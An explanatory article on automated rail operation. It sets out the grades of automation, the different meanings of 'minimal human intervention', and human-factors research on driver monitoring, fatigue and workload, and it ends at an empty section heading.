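# Minimal human intervention in automated rail operation and the design of human oversight

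## How an automated train is controlled and which tasks staff keep

In automated rail operation, technical systems do work that a driver, guard or signaller would otherwise do. It ranges from a commuter train whose driver presses a start button and then watches the line, to a metro train that carries passengers all day without staff on board. Operators and engineers describe nearly all of it as running with "minimal human intervention". An intervention is any human act that changes what an automated train does, from an emergency stop to permission to restart. The number of interventions that remain, who performs them, and how well a person can perform them after hours with little to do depend first on how work is divided between equipment and staff.

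### The layers of control

A train cannot steer, and on steel rails it stops slowly. Its stopping distance is roughly the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, so a metro train at 80 km/h that brakes steadily at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop. A driver in a curved tunnel cannot see that far. Railways have therefore long used equipment and rules to keep trains apart, and automation builds on these.

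The interlocking is the lowest layer of the control system. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines it in *Railway applications* (2025) as a linkage between the controls of points and signals that makes unsafe positions impossible. Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. If one train has a route through a junction, nobody can set a conflicting route for a second train.

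Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart, whether a person or a computer is driving. Each train has a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a specific location. ATP calculates the highest speed at which the train could still stop by that location, using a braking model that allows for worst-case conditions and failures. If the train goes faster, ATP applies the brakes. Some installations also protect against a train dividing, running in the wrong direction or passing a track crew too fast (Dave Keevill, *Implications of Increasing Grade of Automation*, 2017).

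Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates, brakes and stops the train within the limits that ATP enforces. Automatic train supervision manages the timetable from a control centre by assigning trains to journeys, requesting routes for them and adjusting their timing when the service runs late.

On an ordinary trip between two metro stations, with no staff on the train, the layers work in sequence. At departure time, the supervision system requests a route. The interlocking moves the points if necessary and locks them, and ATP extends the train's movement authority to the next platform. Before the train leaves, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, also calls for positive confirmation that no emergency alarm is outstanding, that every train door and platform barrier is closed, secured and clear, and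 that there is no obstacle beside the train or on the track ahead. ATO then accelerates, holds its speed or coasts, and brakes to a mark at the next station. The doors can open only when the train is stationary in the right place with its brakes on.

Even a railway can overlook the difference between ATP and ATO. An ATO fault usually causes only delays if ATP is working, but an ATP fault removes the limit on which automatic driving depends. In 2009 two trains collided near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., killing nine people. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that separates trains, which is a protection failure, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), an Associated Press report. The transit authority nevertheless switched off automatic driving, which its chief executive, Randy Clarke, says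 had nothing to do with the crash, and restored it only in 2024 and 2025.

### The grades of automation

Railways describe the division of labour with a scale, the grade of automation (GoA), which runs from GoA0 to GoA4. The grade follows from who is responsible for each basic function of running a train, staff or system. The European standard EN 62267, written for automated urban lines, sets out the functions in a table that the Office of Rail and Road reproduces. In condensed form:

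| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe separation of trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
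| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Doors, the platform gap, safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, supervising their status | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

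At GoA0 the driver goes slowly enough to stop short of anything in sight, much as a tram driver does. GoA1 is conventional driving under ATP. At GoA2 the train drives itself while a person sits at the front. According to the table, that person looks out for obstacles and people, gets passengers on and off safely, and deals with whatever goes wrong. At GoA3 a member of staff travels on the train but does not need to be at the front. At GoA4 no staff need to be on board.

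In the original table, an S means that a technical system must perform the function. An X means that operations staff are responsible for it, but according to the key the function "may be realised by technical systems", so an X permits automation without requiring it. For example, doors on a GoA2 train may open and close automatically, as IEC's *Railway applications* (2014) notes in its description of that grade, yet staff remain responsible for safe departure. Drivers on two GoA2 railways can therefore have quite different amounts of manual work, and the grade alone does not show how much.

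A physical barrier can sometimes fulfil a task marked S without a sophisticated sensor. Keevill points out that once the attendant is free to walk through the train, a railway must either make hazards on the track sufficiently unlikely or detect them by other means. Walls and platform doors do the first. He calls platform doors "almost a must-have" for GoA4 because they prevent intrusion, whereas a detector only reports it afterwards.

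The scale also describes how a line operates, which can differ from what its equipment could do. The Docklands Light Railway in London opened in 1987 with a design that would permit unattended running, but each train carries a member of staff. The Office of Rail and Road nominally classifies the line as GoA3.

### The people who remain

Trains up to GoA2 have a driver in the cab. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, uses a similar scale for main lines, on which the GoA2 driver starts the automatic driving, checks that the track ahead is clear and can take over in an emergency. An attendant is an onboard staff member who does not normally drive but may handle doors, passengers and emergencies. Attendants on GoA3 trains can usually drive if the automation fails, though they may be several carriages from the controls when it does.

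A remote supervisor oversees several automated trains from a control centre without driving any of them. Under the British principles, this person has a lot to do. Passengers must be able to speak to the control centre from every carriage, and when someone sets off an alarm, the relevant camera picture should appear on the supervisor's screen at once. When a train reports a safety-critical fault, the supervisor decides whether it must stop immediately or can run until there is a convenient time to withdraw it. After obstacle detection stops a train, it may continue only once an authorised person decides that it can. Railway people disagree about how much human involvement this amounts to and whether it is consistent with the word "unattended".

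A remote driver drives one train from a distance, using cameras and transmitted instruments. The signaller, or traffic controller, manages routes and the movement of all trains over an area. A metro may put its signallers and remote supervisors in one room under one employer. On European main lines, the infrastructure manager, which looks after the track and signalling, is commonly a different organisation from the company that runs the train, so staff at the two organisations have to communicate to resolve a question about a stopped train. Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, hold that the driver can be removed only if calls and emergency alerts from the dispatcher always reach a responsible remote operator, who must answer them.

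Recovery staff go out to a train that cannot continue. The Office of Rail and Road allows for three ways of moving such a train once passengers are off it: a competent person drives it from a console on board, someone drives it from the control room, or another train retrieves it. The first two require a clear view of the track and are subject to a speed cap. GoA4 trains often have a small panel for rare manual movements instead of a proper cab.

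The table omits some of what drivers do, such as noticing rough track, a failed installation, an approaching storm or passengers behaving oddly. The regulator lists these as matters that a driver's presence addresses indirectly, and expects an unattended railway to handle them at least as well by other means. Such substitutes use up part of the money saved on drivers. Keevill deducts the cost of roving station staff, extra security and extra maintenance from that saving, but still expects a significant net reduction in cost.

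### Conditions outside normal running

A grade applies only while conditions suit it. The operational design domain, a term borrowed from automated road vehicles, is the set of conditions in which the automation is approved to work: the line, the speeds, the weather, and who or what may be near the track. Anything else is an out-of-design condition, whether or not the automation detects it. The British principles set several such limits without using the term. An unattended train may not continue in its normal configuration when a person is known to be on the track. After unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train that is attended or carries no passengers must first travel the whole line to prove it clear.

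Degraded mode is operation after part of the normal system has failed, usually at lower speed and with more reliance on people. For example, a train might "limp home" after a control failure. Trains may also run slowly when the equipment works but the condition of the line is uncertain. The first train through after an incident may go slowly enough to stop before any obstacle it detects.

The safe state is the condition a system enters when it cannot continue safely. For a train that usually means standing still, which is an advantage over an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. But stopping in a tunnel, for example, may create other problems even though it deals with the risk of collision. If a passenger pulls an alarm between stations, under the British principles controllers direct the train to the next suitable stopping point, where help can reach it. The principles also require an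 evacuation plan for every part of the line, so that people do not sit for long periods in a stationary train.

### Why metros came first, and where deployment stands

Metros reached GoA4 in the 1980s, with Kobe, Lille and Vancouver among the first, because a metro can keep its operational design domain small. IEC defines urban guided transport as running on a guideway segregated from road and pedestrian traffic, and the 2025 edition of its standard removed level crossings from the list of things a guideway includes. A metro's trains are similar and repeat the same journey all day, and one authority can usually specify the trains, platforms and signalling together.

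An open main line offers little of this. It has level crossings, trespassers, fallen trees, and freight trains mixed with fast passenger services. Higher speeds also make it harder to spot hazards in time. At 160 km/h, a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 km to stop, so any sensor that replaces the driver's eyes must detect hazards at least that far ahead. Europe's Rail therefore adds two components to its design for GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines, one to watch the line in the driver's place and one to respond to incidents as the driver would.

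The institutional obstacles may be as hard to overcome. Europe has a common ATP standard, the European Train Control System (ETCS), but Funke and colleagues say it coexists with a wide range of older national systems, particularly in yards and depots. They also warn that freight trains' braking behaviour and ageing locomotives need separate treatment. Solera Jimenez, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *Migration Strategy Research Report*, studied demonstration projects and earlier automation programmes and concluded that success depends mainly on managing the dependencies between organisations, disciplines and national rules. Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in Western Australia, the best-known exception and one of their cases, is consistent with this conclusion. Its driverless trains cross long stretches of open country, but the country is nearly empty and a single company controls the mines,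 the trains and the track.

GoA2 has been part of the common technical rules for European main lines since 2023, while higher grades are still at the demonstration stage. Europe's Rail reports that a pilot train on the Kopidlno line in Czechia ran with eight interoperable combinations of equipment. It has since presented work from 2026 on a regional line there that is in regular use. The passenger shunting trials that Funke and colleagues reviewed still required a second driver on the train.

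The most authoritative count for metros comes from UITP, the international association of public transport. Its *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) gives a total of 2,279 km of GoA4 line in 60 cities at the end of 2023, compared with 13 cities in 2000. That was 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its lines. The length had grown by 75% since 2020, and two-thirds of it was in the Asia-Pacific region. Six automated lines have since opened in Riyadh. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the operator RATP Dev, gives a current figure of more than 2,300 km and a projected doubling by 2030. The current figure looks low, given the Riyadh lines. The projection comes from a February 2024 market analysis by the trade publisher Railway Gazette International, so it is nearly three years old. Automated metros are clearly growing, but most metro passengers still travel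 on trains with a driver.

The United States has few driverless rail lines. Honolulu runs an elevated one that will reach 19 miles, and cities such as Detroit and Miami have small, older systems. In April 2026 the board of Washington's Metro backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers to keep passengers off the tracks. Trains could then run with no worker in the cab as early as 2033. Los Angeles is reviewing the environmental impact of a new automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. Both projects face financial and technical hurdles. Clarke, whose agency would run the Washington trains, told the Associated Press that Metro would still need people to maintain the track and respond to emergencies.

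## What people mean by minimal human intervention

"Minimal human intervention" appears to have no official definition. The task tables in EN 62267 and IEC 62290-1, the standards that define the grades of automation, don't specify an amount of intervention. The glossary in the Office of Rail and Road's principles for unattended trains has no entry for "intervention" either.

People use "minimal human intervention" in at least five ways. Some mean that a person watches one train continuously and rarely has to act. Others mean that one person supervises several trains and handles exceptions, or that nobody watches until the automation sends an alert. It can also mean that only a few decisions are left to people, such as whether a stopped train may restart. Many managers use it to mean reducing staff, interventions or costs. People who agree that a line should run with minimal intervention may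 therefore want quite different control rooms.

### Five arrangements behind one phrase

The GoA2 driver's job is to watch continuously. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, analysed the tasks of Swedish train drivers before and after a change from GoA1 to GoA2. They expect the job to shift towards supervisory monitoring, with more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill.

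The watcher can also be far from the train. *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for the Dutch operator NS in which a remote driver sat at a modified cab desk in Utrecht, 116 km from the line. The train ran under ATO among ordinary traffic, at up to 125 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The remote driver followed the camera pictures and the ATO display, and could take control by moving the brake lever. Once, when ATO had not begun to brake for a red signal, the remote driver did not want to wait any longer and braked. ATO on this train generally braked late, so a watcher could not easily tell late braking from no braking. Handover in this arrangement often depends on what the remote driver notices and how long they are willing to wait.

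In supervision by exception, one person oversees several trains. For freight, Funke and colleagues describe a remote supervisor who can oversee multiple trains while ATO drives them. When one of the trains needs remote driving, a single remote driver takes charge of that train alone. Their requirements for voice calls mention a remote driver with more than one train, but add that this is "probably not going to happen". According to Alstom's *Who drives the driverless train?*, a driverless metro always has a human operator in the control centre. A supervisor with twenty trains cannot follow each one as a driver would. Alarms and displays have to identify the train with a problem so that the supervisor can decide what can wait.

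Under help on request, nobody has to watch until the automation sends a takeover request, a signal that a person must take control or decide something. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center argues that the automation should detect its own limits and call remote staff when a situation exceeds them. His case is largely economic. He thinks the first 70 to 80 percent of the work of automating a main line is tractable, and that automation will probably do it better than human drivers. The rest includes missing train protection, poor positioning, faults that are hard to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans who force the doors. Automating all of that would cost too much, and people are good at solving such problems and talking to others about them. The percentages are illustrative,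 not measured.

Help on request differs from continuous watching in what the person may do between interventions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two using a scale adapted from road vehicles. Under "partial autonomy" the operator must stay engaged and be ready to intervene immediately. Under "conditional autonomy" the operator "can safely turn their attention away" but must still respond to a request. Even if both operators intervened only once a month, only the second could do something else in between. Conditional autonomy depends on the automation detecting situations it cannot handle, and railways may be reluctant to rely on that alone. For automated shunting at GoA4, Funke and colleagues expect to need both monitoring and an automatic alert.

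Reserved decisions are those that require a person's permission, even if the system does all the driving and watching. The British principles, for example, require this permission before a train restarts after stopping for an obstacle. A train also needs a person's permission to enter a tunnel or station with a known fire. An authorised person must decide whether a train may continue after its doors repeatedly fail to close, or after someone has opened a door without authorisation. Reaction speed matters little for these decisions, since the train is usually stationary. Neither the automation nor a human command may start a train while its doors are obstructed and not proven closed and locked.

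Finally, the phrase can describe a target for reliability or staffing. Keevill says a GoA4 system should be reliable enough to need no operator intervention except after failures of extremely low probability. UITP (2021) says automation removes the constraint of "one train-one employee". A railway that needs a driver for every train has a reason to run large trains, because each driver then moves more people. Without that constraint, it can run smaller trains more often.

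Cost is usually another motive. Erskine and Milburn (2019) observe in *Digital Train Control* that metros can get most of the gains in capacity, safety and energy from GoA2, and that metros pursue GoA4 more for staffing and flexible service. They cite operating costs up to 30% lower in some cases. On Rio Tinto's iron-ore line the saving is partly time, because a manually driven train typically stopped three times on a journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour. In the United States, the Associated Press reports a dispute over whether long-term labour savings justify the initial expense of driverless trains. Funke and colleagues review a tram project whose stated aim is to improve depot productivity "by reducing manual intervention". Its planned uses include parking, washing and pre-departure checks, so "intervention" there covers routine depot labour unrelated to emergencies.

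The table sets out what each meaning implies for the people on duty.

| Meaning | Who monitors | What starts a handover | What the person must be ready to do | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | One person per train, in the cab or at a remote desk | The person notices a problem, or the automation signals one | Brake or take over at once | The driver, for the watching and the response; the operating company, for the automation |
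| Supervision by exception | One remote supervisor for several trains, with the help of alarms | An alarm, a call or something odd on a display | Decide which train comes first, then direct it or pass it to a remote driver | The supervisor, for the response; the operating company, for the alarms and the workload |
| Help on request | The automation monitors itself and the train | A takeover request | Leave other work, find out what has happened, then decide or drive | The operating company, until someone accepts the request; then that person, for what he or she does |
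| Reserved decisions | The automation, up to the point of decision | The train reaches a point where the rules require permission | Examine the evidence, then give or refuse permission | The authorised person, for the decision; the operating company, for the quality of the evidence |
| A number to bring down | Managers, afterwards, from records | The number does not specify one | Whatever the arrangement behind the number requires | The company that sets the target; the number identifies nobody on duty |

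The last column describes responsibility for the work and is partly inference. Legal liability depends on national law and can fall on a different party. Brandenburger, in the European Union Agency for Railways paper, warns against letting technology carry out a task while a person is legally responsible for it, and wants actions and responsibility to stay together wherever possible. This is hard to achieve during a handover. Fisher and colleagues describe self-driving cars in which responsibility passes to the human when the car fails in a dangerous situation. On a railway that relied on help on request, the same arrangement would make someone responsible who had been allowed to look elsewhere until seconds before. This is easier to avoid if the train can stop and wait, because the person can take time to understand the situation before accepting control.

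### What "minimal" counts

"Minimal" can refer to how often people act, how long each action takes, how many people the railway needs, or how much those people are allowed to decide. One of these can decrease while another increases.

The Dutch trial shows that the frequency of intervention is a poor measure of the driver's work. Most signal readings needed no correction, but the remote driver still had to watch the whole run. At 125 km/h, the driver had about one second to correct a reading, because the cameras read signals reliably only 30 to 40 metres before the train passed them. In that second the driver had to see the proposed reading, compare it with the signal, enter the right colour and number, specify whether either was flashing, and confirm. Braakman and colleagues found that drivers generally could not do this at full speed and managed it only at lower speeds or when the system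 read the signal earlier.

Frequency and duration also need separating when one person looks after many trains. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor has twenty trains, and each needs half an hour of help once every 50 hours. The supervisor gets one call every two and a half hours and averages 12 minutes' work an hour. If each train instead needs a 30-second confirmation twice an hour, the supervisor handles 40 calls an hour, one every 90 seconds on average, for a total of 20 minutes' work. The second job has a hundred times as many interventions but less than twice the work. It would probably be more tiring, but the first would require much more skill when a call came. An operator that reports only the rate of interventions therefore leaves out how long they take and how much skill they need.

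Automation can reduce one person's work while adding to another's. In a Dutch simulation with drivers and controllers, Dressler and colleagues found that GoA2 increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because the information from ATO did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures. Remote driving has so far needed extra staff too. NS wanted it because shunting drivers spend much of their time waiting or travelling between station and yard. But Funke and colleagues conclude that the trial version was unviable for a train company because it needed a second driver on board. That driver was there partly because the remote desk had no safety voice link to the signaller. The trials show that a train can drive itself for most of a journey while the railway employs more people to run it. Test conditions inflate staffing, however, so the trials are not a guide to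 how many people a finished service would need.

Staffing figures also need a denominator. If a metro doubles the number of trains in service and keeps the same workforce, it halves its staff per train. UITP's point about "one train-one employee" concerns this ratio, so it can hold even if the total workforce stays level or grows.

A person's authority is harder to measure. Funke and colleagues want remote-control functions to match the driver's authority without permanent human involvement, so that a remote driver can make short, targeted interventions. The remote driver would rarely be in control but could do nearly everything a driver can. An official who may only allow or refuse a restart has much narrower authority, though the decision may be just as serious.

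Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy, meaning how far a system can do without people, from its scope, meaning how much it undertakes. This matters when setting a target for fewer interventions, because a system with a wider scope may take on tasks that it cannot fully perform alone. A metro train in a sealed tunnel might run for weeks without help. If the operator extended the line to an open route with level crossings, even a more capable train might need help every day. The number of interventions would rise because the operational design domain had grown, and a manager who judged the automation by that number alone would wrongly conclude that it had got worse. A fair comparison needs the same line, conditions and definition of an intervention.

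### Why the grade does not settle the meaning

Each higher grade gives more functions to the system, but even GoA4 can involve staff. In the EN 62267 table, the GoA4 entry for detecting and handling emergencies is "S and/or staff in Operational Control Centre", where S is a technical system. The wording permits a system alone, staff alone or both. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cybersecurity, gives the entry only as "System". It also includes degraded operation in the same row, although the EN 62267 entry does not mention it.

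The standard is the better guide for anyone specifying a railway. The paper defines the grade by only one of the permitted arrangements, probably to keep its diagram simple, since it also recommends planning for degraded modes and "meaningful human oversight". Under the standard, a railway may need trained people in the control centre, with cameras, voice links and authority to act, and someone designing from the paper's definition could leave them out of the budget.

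Other descriptions of GoA4 differ in smaller ways. Europe's Rail defines it by the absence of onboard staff and does not mention the control centre. Erskine and Milburn allow disruption to be handled by control-centre staff or by staff who can reach the train quickly, but the EN 62267 entry does not include the second group. Funke and colleagues give freight trains at GoA4 a remote supervisor and a remote driver as fallback, but in their chapter on voice communication they describe GoA4 as having no remote driver and "perhaps a supervisor".

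The British regulator has also changed its wording. The Office of Rail and Road's consultation draft *Additional factors to considered for operation of passenger trains in GOA4* (2022) describes a digital system that replaces the functions of both driver and signaller. By 2024, the regulator described the system as taking over the driver's functions but only "a number of" those that signallers or controllers traditionally perform. The later version fits better with the rest of the document, which gives controllers a long list of decisions.

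Even the terms are used inconsistently. According to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, a summary of research by a benchmarking group, most unattended lines are GoA4. But "unattended train operation" is the name for GoA4 in EN 62267, so all unattended lines should be GoA4. Perhaps the group counts some lines as unattended even though their trains carry an attendant.

The grade is applied even more loosely to freight. Erskine and Milburn class Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains as GoA4 but acknowledge that the project has not solved every problem of watching an open track, which the grade assigns to the system. The company satisfied the Australian regulator with a safety case for a remote area. The same label therefore covers a metro with platform doors and an ore train in open country, although the work left for people is very different.

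The term GoA2 is also ambiguous. It normally implies a driver in the cab, but the Dutch researchers also use it for their remotely watched train because a person still monitors the automatic driving. By their usage, a later version without the safety driver would still be GoA2, even with nobody on board. That train could have one person watching it continuously, while a GoA4 train could share a supervisor with twenty others.

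*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) points out that the standard's grades were a response to railways that already existed. It also describes a Chinese scheme that subdivides GoA3 and GoA4 by the driving tasks the system performs and the operational design domain in which it performs them. This scheme would help to show when a train needs a person, but not whether that person is watching, waiting for a call or holding a reserved power.

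Much of the remaining human work never appears in a grade table. Erskine and Milburn explain that a safety-critical system is safe only if certain conditions hold, and that when the technology cannot guarantee one of them, engineers pass it to people, usually as a task in the rule book. The British manual for train drivers runs to 948 pages. An operator that wants to know how much intervention a new system needs will learn more from the system's list of such conditions than from its grade. Erskine and Milburn reserve the word "autonomous" for a system that leaves no such tasks to people and can make its own decisions in unforeseen situations. By that definition, most GoA4 metros are automatic but not autonomous, because they follow prepared rules in a controlled environment and staff deal with whatever the rules don't cover.

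### One stopped train under all five meanings

Suppose a metro train with 800 passengers is in a tunnel when its obstacle detector registers something on the track. The brakes stop the train between two stations, and automatic train protection (ATP) keeps the train behind at a safe distance, all without needing a person. What happens next depends on which kind of minimal intervention the railway has chosen.

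With continuous watching, the driver is at the front and already looking at the track. At GoA2 the driver is responsible for avoiding obstacles, so the detector is an aid, and the driver may have braked before the detector reacted. The driver can often see whether the object is a plastic sheet or a person, and can tell the traffic controller and the passengers within a minute. A remote driver has the same duty but sees only what the cameras show, which may not include an object close under the front of the train.

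Under supervision by exception, a supervisor responsible for twenty trains might receive an alarm from one that is in a tunnel. The supervisor opens the camera view, talks to the passengers, holds other trains if necessary and considers whether to send staff into the tunnel. The supervisor knows less about the train than its driver would, but more about the line, and may know that contractors were working in the tunnel overnight. The other nineteen trains still need supervision. If one of them also raises an alarm, the supervisor has to leave one set of passengers waiting or hand a train to a colleague.

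With help on request, nobody is monitoring the train when it stops, so the person who accepts the request must first find out where the train is, what the detector registered and what is happening nearby. They might then resolve the problem or drive the train slowly forward by remote control. This arrangement suits an obstacle stop because the detector has already detected the problem and the train is standing still. If the detector had missed the object, the automation would not have requested help, and nobody would have been watching the train.

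If people only make reserved decisions, the system can hold the other trains, play an announcement and collect the images before it involves anyone. An authorised person then decides whether the train may continue. Under the British principles, that person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to go on. A picture of clear track may not be enough, because it does not show what the detector registered. The object could have blown away, or it could be under the train. If the control room cannot establish the cause, someone has to go and look, which may take half an hour even though the decision itself takes seconds.

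The passengers may not wait that long. If one of them forces a door, the British principles require the railway to alert the controllers, act to stop approaching trains and disconnect the electrical supply. If anyone gets onto the track, normal unattended running must stop. The railway may then have to evacuate the train, and its plan must retain control and get people out at least as well as staff on board would. A single reserved decision can therefore come to involve the control room, a recovery team and possibly the emergency services.

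The same stop can add a different number of interventions to a railway's record, depending on what the railway counts. A railway that counts only manual driving records no intervention if the train restarts automatically after a person gives permission, while one that counts all human acts records the permission. Braakman and colleagues logged "manual or system interventions" in their trial, so their method might also count the automatic braking. If a railway runs 50 trains for 18 hours a day and records one intervention, its rate for that day is one per 900 train-hours. If the train stood for 25 minutes with 800 passengers aboard, they lost about 333 hours in total, which a count of interventions would not include.

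## Watching from the cab while the train drives itself

A GoA2 driver has less manual work than a GoA1 driver but is still responsible for the track ahead, the doors and most emergencies. Safety depends on how well the driver can keep watch when almost nothing happens, and on how much the driver can still do after noticing a problem.

### The job between two stations

Trains on London's Northern line run under automatic train operation (ATO) by default. At a platform, the driver opens the doors, watches passengers on a cab monitor about 10 by 15 cm, and closes the doors. A pilot light shows that the doors are closed and the train can move. The driver checks the platform pictures once more, starts ATO, and should keep checking them until the last carriage has left. ATO then drives to the next station while the driver monitors the displays and looks for obstructions ahead. *Archway and Chalk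 Farm* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), contrasts the low workload between stations with the close attention each stop requires.

On a main line the quiet periods are longer. Mattias Holmgren's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* predicts how ATO would change each of the driver's tasks on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, based on what drivers of the X52 Regina passenger train do there today. ATO would drive and stop the train, recalculate its driving when the timetable changed, and limit the braking force on slippery rails, where a driver would brake earlier and more gently. The driver would still look out for vehicles, animals and people, monitor the train's instruments, and deal with faults. The driver would also close the doors alone, a task now shared with the attendant. If the train reached a section where ATO may not operate, the driver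 would have to take over, or the train would make an emergency stop.

Holmgren expects drivers to make fewer decisions but carry more responsibility for the safety-critical ones, and warns of mode confusion, in which drivers are unsure whether they or the train is in control. The risks Holmgren lists are reasonable predictions based on current practice and published research, but they have not yet been checked. Holmgren recommends doing so through expert workshops or by observing real GoA2 operation.

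Drivers also take back the controls when conditions are unsuitable for ATO. In Washington, these conditions include severe weather, running in both directions over a single track, and passing through a junction with a signal failure, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026). A driver who has spent most of the week watching may therefore have to drive by hand when driving is unusually difficult.

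### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with chemical and other process plants and included examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and little opportunity to practise them.

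Manual skill deteriorates first in its finer points, such as timing and how hard to move a control. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and corrects instead of making a few well-judged adjustments. On a train, that could mean braking too late for a platform and then too hard. Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have them. A metro that has run under ATO for twenty years is already recruiting operators who lack that manual experience.

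A person who takes over also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has to act within seconds can use only what they have already noticed.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring rests on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. She concluded from such work that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She therefore wanted automatic alarms to detect rare abnormalities, but pointed out that somebody would then have to notice when the alarms failed. Checking the automation's decisions is no easier for a person, since engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into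 account.

The half-hour figure should be applied to railways with caution. A metro driver operates the doors every few minutes, while the driver of a long-distance train may go much longer without a stop. *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving* describes an experiment in which 15 drivers completed a long test of sustained attention. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, performance did not decline over time. Instead, the drivers sometimes slipped into responding automatically, and just before an error their responses tended to be faster and their heart rates lower. If attention lapses briefly rather than declining steadily, shorter periods of duty will not necessarily prevent errors.

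Bainbridge also allowed that where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the automation can do it without waiting for a person. A train can usually stop, so a fault that the automation detects need not require the driver to take over quickly. The driver's vigilance matters most for what the automation does not detect, when there may be no alarm to alert the driver.

### What the simulators have shown

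The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run a series of simulator studies with professional drivers. In *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) measured fatigue in 26 drivers over two hours, in manual and automated driving, using physiological measurements and the drivers' own ratings. Fatigue rose significantly during the session. This rise alone doesn't show that automation caused the fatigue, because two hours of manual driving may also make people tired.

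A later experiment, reported by Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, compared grades of automation directly by assigning 32 drivers to different grades for a simulated two-hour working period. Some did the driver's job at GoA2, the intermediate grade. Others worked as control-centre staff, who monitored highly automated trains remotely and drove them by hand when the system asked for help during a disruption. The drivers rated their sleepiness before and after the period, and their workload on a standard questionnaire. The GoA2 drivers reported more fatigue than the high-grade group but a lower workload, so their fatigue evidently did not come from working harder.

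In his doctoral thesis, *Remote Control of Automation* (2021), Brandenburger attributed the pattern to monotony. Across several laboratory studies at three grades, intermediate automation combined with increasing monotony worsened fatigue, workload and the handling of failures, whereas the more varied work at high grades improved all three. In *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, Naumann and Brandenburger suggest that these difficulties and GoA2's limited capacity gains may favour going on to GoA3 with remote staff. They were also developing a prototype workplace for such staff, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The advantage of high grades may also depend on how often the simulated trains needed help, since a remote operator who gets one call a shift could be as bored as a driver.

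DLR's workload study is the most informative about the effect of ATO itself, because it separates ATO from other changes in the cab. *Automation in Railway Operations* (Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, 2018) reports how 29 drivers worked in a simulator built from a real cab. All of them first drove by hand on a rural stretch with conventional German train protection. Then, on a high-speed line with ETCS, which displays speeds and movement authorities in the cab, 14 drove by hand and 15 monitored ATO. Drivers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 200, where 100 was the level they considered ideal.

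The drivers averaged 96 on the rural stretch. On the ETCS line the average was 75 for manual driving and 66 with ATO. Both groups on the ETCS line were therefore well below their own ideal, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Most of the drop from the rural average was already present in manual driving on the ETCS line. In-cab signalling may have caused it, or the high-speed line may have been duller than the rural one. The researchers' general conclusion that more automation lowers drivers' workload goes further than the comparison between manual and automatic driving on ETCS supports.

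That comparison also doesn't show that ATO makes no difference. Scores varied widely between drivers, so the 95% confidence interval around the 9-point gap runs from a 30-point reduction under ATO to an 11-point increase. The researchers would have needed about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points. A sample of about 30 can be enough to detect large effects that most people experience, such as growing sleepy, but it provides little information about rare failures. If 30 drivers each met one hazard and all responded, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would be intolerable on a real line.

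Simulators may also make ATO look better than it is. Brandenburger and colleagues note that drivers new to ATO are curious about it, which may keep them alert. Most people would lose that curiosity after a thousand shifts. In the more recent Dutch simulation, which Julia Lo and colleagues describe in the same report as Holmgren's analysis, the seven drivers had roughly the same workload with ATO as when driving manually. But the equipment could not simulate an emergency, and every ATO session repeated a scenario the drivers had already met that morning, which they agreed made it easier.

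### What a watchful driver can prevent

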